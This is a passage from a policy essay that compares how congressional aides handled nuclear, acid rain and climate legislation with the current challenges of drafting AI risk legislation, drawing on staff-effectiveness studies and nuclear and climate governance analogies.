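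| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Over 7 years by Andres | Schumer, majority leader | Moderate, with inflation a bigger worry | Senate, 51–50 | Much repealed or shortened after 3 years |

### What the successful aides had in common

Long preparation did not guarantee success. Greg Dotson prepared longest and his bill failed in the Senate, while the Nunn-Lugar aides wrote theirs in days and won 86 votes. Public attention seems to have mattered more. Only the side trying to stop a treaty clearly won while attention was low.

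Most of the successful aides worked for a senior member who stayed in Congress. Leonard Weiss kept a committee job through two spells in the minority because John Glenn remained the senior Democrat, and Richard Lugar's staff defended the Soviet programme for two decades after the vote. The exception is Jon Kyl, who was in his first Senate term when he organised the defeat of the test ban, though he depended on Jesse Helms to hold the treaty in committee and Trent Lott to schedule the vote.

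Having a text ready before the policy window opened usually helped. George Mitchell's committee had approved three acid rain bills by the time a friendlier president took office, and the clean energy credits of 2022 had been through years of drafts. The Nunn-Lugar aides were an exception. They started writing after the Soviet Union had begun to collapse, but they knew the subject and had watched a similar proposal fail a week earlier.

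Outside researchers supplied a Harvard study of Soviet weapons, the design for acid rain trading and the allowance reserve in the later climate bills. The 1978 export act apparently drew little on outside studies. Weiss worked out its text mainly with agencies and other senators' aides, though he had been a professor until shortly before.

Nearly all the laws also depended on contacts in the other party. The Inflation Reduction Act was an exception. It passed without any Republican votes, and Republicans cut it back within three years. The health insurance law of 2010 also passed without Republican votes, but it has survived. Congress relaxed the nuclear test sanctions of 1994 soon after they began to cost farmers money, so who bears the cost of a law may matter as much as who voted for it.

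### Do experienced aides make members more productive?

Eight cases, chosen partly because somebody recorded them, can't show whether experienced aides help in general. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) tested this with records of every House member's personal staff from 1994 to 2013. It compared how long each member's legislative aides had worked in Congress with the member's Legislative Effectiveness Score. The score counts how many of a member's own bills reach each of five stages, from introduction to law, and gives important bills more weight than commemorative ones. The average member scores 1.

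For the average member, the combined experience of all legislative aides made no statistically significant difference, but five more years of experience for the longest-serving aide went with a score about 17 percent higher (margin of error 5 to 29 percent). The increase was about 36 percent for committee chairs and 14 percent for everyone else. First-term members also did better if their staff had more experience, but hiring more aides or spending more on them had no measurable effect. In 2013 and 2014, fewer than a quarter of representatives employed a legislative aide with ten years' experience.

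The main doubt is that effective members may attract and keep experienced aides. Crosson and colleagues reply that they compared each member with the same member in other years, so a lasting interest in lawmaking cannot explain the result. Their claim that this "fully counters" the objection goes too far, because a member who decides to get serious about legislation may hire a veteran that same year, and an aide may stay longer in an office because its bills are passing. The results for first-term members are weaker evidence still, because they compare different people.

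A change that members did not choose gives somewhat better evidence. Representatives could use official House resources to employ shared staff for their caucuses until the new Republican majority ended the practice in 1995. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that caucus leaders became less effective afterwards, even after adjusting for their party's standing and their own positions. But they lost aides of every kind, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of long service.

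Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, followed roughly 15,000 House aides from 2016 to 2022, including about 2,800 who changed offices. If an office introduces more bills after an aide arrives, and the aide's old office introduces fewer, they attribute part of the change to the aide. They estimate that staff account for at least 40 percent of the gap in bills introduced between the more productive half of offices and the less productive half. The staff share was also about 40 percent for bills that became law, but only 20 to 25 percent for bills that left committee or passed the House, stages where committee staff and party leaders have more influence.

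In Kao and Ji's data, an office's output did not change until the aide arrived, so aides were probably not just moving to offices that were already improving. But the study measures differences between individual aides, not the value of experience. Its method would also attribute to an aide any bills supplied by a lobbyist who followed them to a new office.

Committees may get more from extra staff than members' offices do. LegBranch's *How committee staffers clear the runway for legislative action in Congress* finds that a 50 percent increase in a committee's staff goes with 25 percent more important bills sent to the House and 18 percent more hearings. Some of that may be because committees hire when they expect a busy year.

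These studies make it likely that a veteran aide helps a member to pass more bills, especially if the member already has power. That fits the importance of senior sponsors in the historical cases. But the studies mostly count bills, and the effectiveness score leaves out amendments and obstruction. It would not reflect the work of Kyl's staff in defeating a treaty, or the two words, "committed to", that probably saved the Nunn-Lugar programme.

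### A subject that changes between drafts

The problems that AI legislation has to address are changing faster than acid rain did. Mitchell's aides worked on acid rain for nine years, and they were dealing with sulphur dioxide throughout. Mitt Romney's bill of December 2024 did not cover AI systems that act dangerously on their own. By December 2026, Lori Trahan was writing rules for companies that use AI to build new AI with little human involvement.

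Definitions can go out of date as well. Romney's bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a company could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the calculations, and the law would not apply to the new model. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the general point that more efficient methods can improve AI without better chips. The 2026 draft relied partly on a company's revenue instead. A revenue test may last longer, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is.

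Nuclear aides also had to write for a situation that was changing quickly. The Nunn-Lugar law still applied after the Soviet Union dissolved because it covered "any successor entity". The 1978 export act has lasted because its test is whether a country's nuclear plants are open to inspectors, whatever kind of reactor the country wants to buy. Such wording has to refer to something stable, such as a country or a ton of greenhouse gas. People who write AI bills have not yet agreed on an equivalent.

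### Evidence that companies control

Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but its developer knows much more about how it behaved before then. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 essay, describes how Anthropic itself alerted the world to the power of its Mythos model. The federal office that tests models does so only by agreement with the companies. Governments, by contrast, controlled nuclear technology from the beginning. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that many name the dominance of private industry in AI as a major difference.

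But government control did not make the evidence easy for Congress to get. Weiss doubted what two presidents certified about Pakistan's bomb, and he needed friendly officials to tell him how little China had promised. Climate aides faced companies that did their own research and had reasons to exaggerate the cost of cutting pollution. The acid rain law addressed part of the problem by requiring power plants to measure their emissions continuously, and the audits in the 2026 AI draft have a similar purpose.

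Climate aides had one advantage over aides who work on AI. James Hansen and other government scientists could study the atmosphere without Exxon's permission, but outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees or a law requires it.

### Low pay and short careers

According to Kao and Ji, the average personal aide in the House earns just under $45,000 a year and stays in Congress for a little over two years, and many leave to become lobbyists. Those averages cover every job in an office, including answering the mail. First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that House staffing began to fall again in 2025 because budgets had stayed flat. Offices are also hiring more interns and fewer permanent junior staff, so fewer people are starting careers like Weiss's or Dotson's.

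AI companies can pay far more than Congress, and aides who understand the technology are obvious hires. None of these figures separates AI specialists from other aides, so it is hard to tell how many specialists Congress is losing to these companies.

Earlier aides also left for industry. Andrew Wheeler lobbied for a coal company, and Kenneth Myers III joined a defence contractor. Others came to Congress from outside. Karen Billups had lobbied for a power company, and Weiss gave up a professorship. Someone like Weiss might turn down a job at an AI company, but the gap in pay is probably wider now, and Congress can't count on finding many such people.

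### No established agency

Staff working on AI risk have no agency with powers comparable to those that the arms control and climate staff could rely on. Weiss wrote rules for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to apply, and the Nunn-Lugar aides had the Pentagon to carry out their program. Dotson could build the methane charge on the Clean Air Act, which the EPA already enforced.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that both problems need "administrative capacity", meaning agencies with large, skilled staffs. Hatz reports that several researchers want a single outside body with clear authority to audit AI companies or respond to incidents. Possible templates include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen the bodies that already oversee product safety, bank loans and weapons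 testing. Their approach suits many uses of AI, but it is less clear which of those bodies would be responsible for a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

The contrast with the earlier cases is real but easy to exaggerate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was less than two years old when Weiss came to Congress, although it had inherited staff from an older agency. Established agencies can also delay action. Pentagon officials were slow to spend the Nunn-Lugar money, and Reagan's EPA kept asking for more research on acid rain. People hired by a new AI agency would at least have no older programme to protect.

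### Bills that cross many committees

Divided committee jurisdiction is the weakest of the supposed differences between AI and the earlier cases. The June 2026 draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, and members are still arguing about whether AI should have its own. But the 1978 export bill had to get through three Senate committees, and the chairman of the House agriculture committee won a large concession on Waxman-Markey. Carbon dioxide, like AI, involved almost every part of the economy. Nunn and Lugar avoided much of the problem by attaching their amendments to an unrelated bill, and the sponsor of an AI bill could try the same.

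### The argument over nuclear models

Most published comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are about international control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of the clearest precedents for governing advanced AI, because they combine legal commitments with inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main framework for military AI. Its reasons include comparable stakes and the intuitions about nuclear deterrence that people in AI already share. Those shared intuitions make the comparison easier to explain but not more accurate.

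Horowitz and Kahn object to the nuclear model on three grounds. AI has many uses, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. A country also cannot make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which other countries can withhold, but AI has no ingredient as easy to control. A few companies dominate advanced chips for now, but smugglers have taken large numbers of these chips to China and competitors may catch up. Finally, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its ability. They accept that a superintelligent system might change this, but consider the idea unproven.

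The second objection is the most serious, and it depends on facts that may change. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that nuclear-style control could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes widely accessible, he thinks the rules for genetic engineering would be a better guide. The choice of model therefore depends largely on how cheaply people will be able to build or copy dangerous systems.

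The first objection oversimplifies nuclear history. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most proliferation crises were disputes over where peaceful use ended. Governments negotiated that line and adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. India's supposedly civilian programme, which led to its 1974 test, is an example.

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it includes failures. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and one study in the review concludes that rivals would probably reject an AI plan that preserved an American lead. Hatz acknowledges that there has been only one nuclear age, and people can draw quite different lessons from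 it. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) uses the period to argue for clear federal rules that would help secure American leadership in AI.

These disagreements matter less when comparing congressional work because, even if chips are nothing like uranium, a nuclear bill and an AI bill both need 60 senators to end a filibuster.

### The argument over climate models

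The Resources essay compares AI risk with climate change on economic grounds. Even a small chance of irreversible catastrophe can justify a strong policy, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued about warming in 2014. The essay adds that the worst climate risks are decades or more away, while some experts expect catastrophic AI risks within several years. If they are right, AI risk staff will not have the nine years that the acid rain aides had to improve a bill. The essay also warns that carbon prices and other well-studied policies are still "gathering dust".

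Some writers want to apply carbon pricing's basic method to AI anyway. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on the computing power used for the riskiest training runs, with permits that companies could trade. Independent evaluators would adjust how many permits each company needed based on its safeguards. If two companies each wanted to use 10 units of computing power, the one with strong safeguards might have its requirement multiplied by 0.8 and need 8 permits, while a careless competitor with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 15. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, have a different purpose, which is to reward efficiency so that AI uses less energy and smaller companies and universities can afford to take part.

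Christoph prefers computing power as a measure because regulators can count it, whereas judging what a model can do is subjective. But his multiplier requires those same judgements. He also concedes that "compute is not harm", and this is a bigger problem than he allows. Capping total sulphur dioxide worked because the damage from each ton added up. But one badly trained model could cause a disaster even if the industry stayed well below its cap.

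International climate policy offers other models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It succeeded partly because scientists agreed on the danger and industry had substitutes. Neither condition clearly holds for AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests building scientific agreement with methods borrowed from the United Nations climate panel, whose scientists have produced six major assessments since 1988.

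For Congress, the most relevant climate research may be Roger Karapin and David Vogel's 2026 book *When Federal Climate Policy Works*. According to King's College London's *Unlearning Climate Change*, a hostile review, they find that federal climate policies succeeded only when they were narrow, avoided new costs for industry and did not directly try to cut emissions or fossil fuel use. They advise aiming low. Second Thoughts predicts a similar outcome for AI, with a patchwork of whatever measures are politically possible.

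The climate cases mostly support Karapin and Vogel. The carbon caps failed, and Congress delayed the methane charge by ten years before most companies had paid anything. The Inflation Reduction Act was broad, but it relied mainly on subsidies. Acid rain is a partial exception because 89 senators voted to impose direct costs on power plants, but the parties were less divided on the environment then.

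The reviewers reply that the book assumes the future will resemble the past. They argue that voters and businesses will see their interests differently as warming does more damage. That could happen with AI too, and perhaps sooner, since many members took up the subject within weeks of the incidents and warnings of 2026. But a shock does not always produce strict rules. India's nuclear test helped bring them about within four years. The hot summer of 1988 made global warming front-page news, but Congress still has not capped carbon dioxide.
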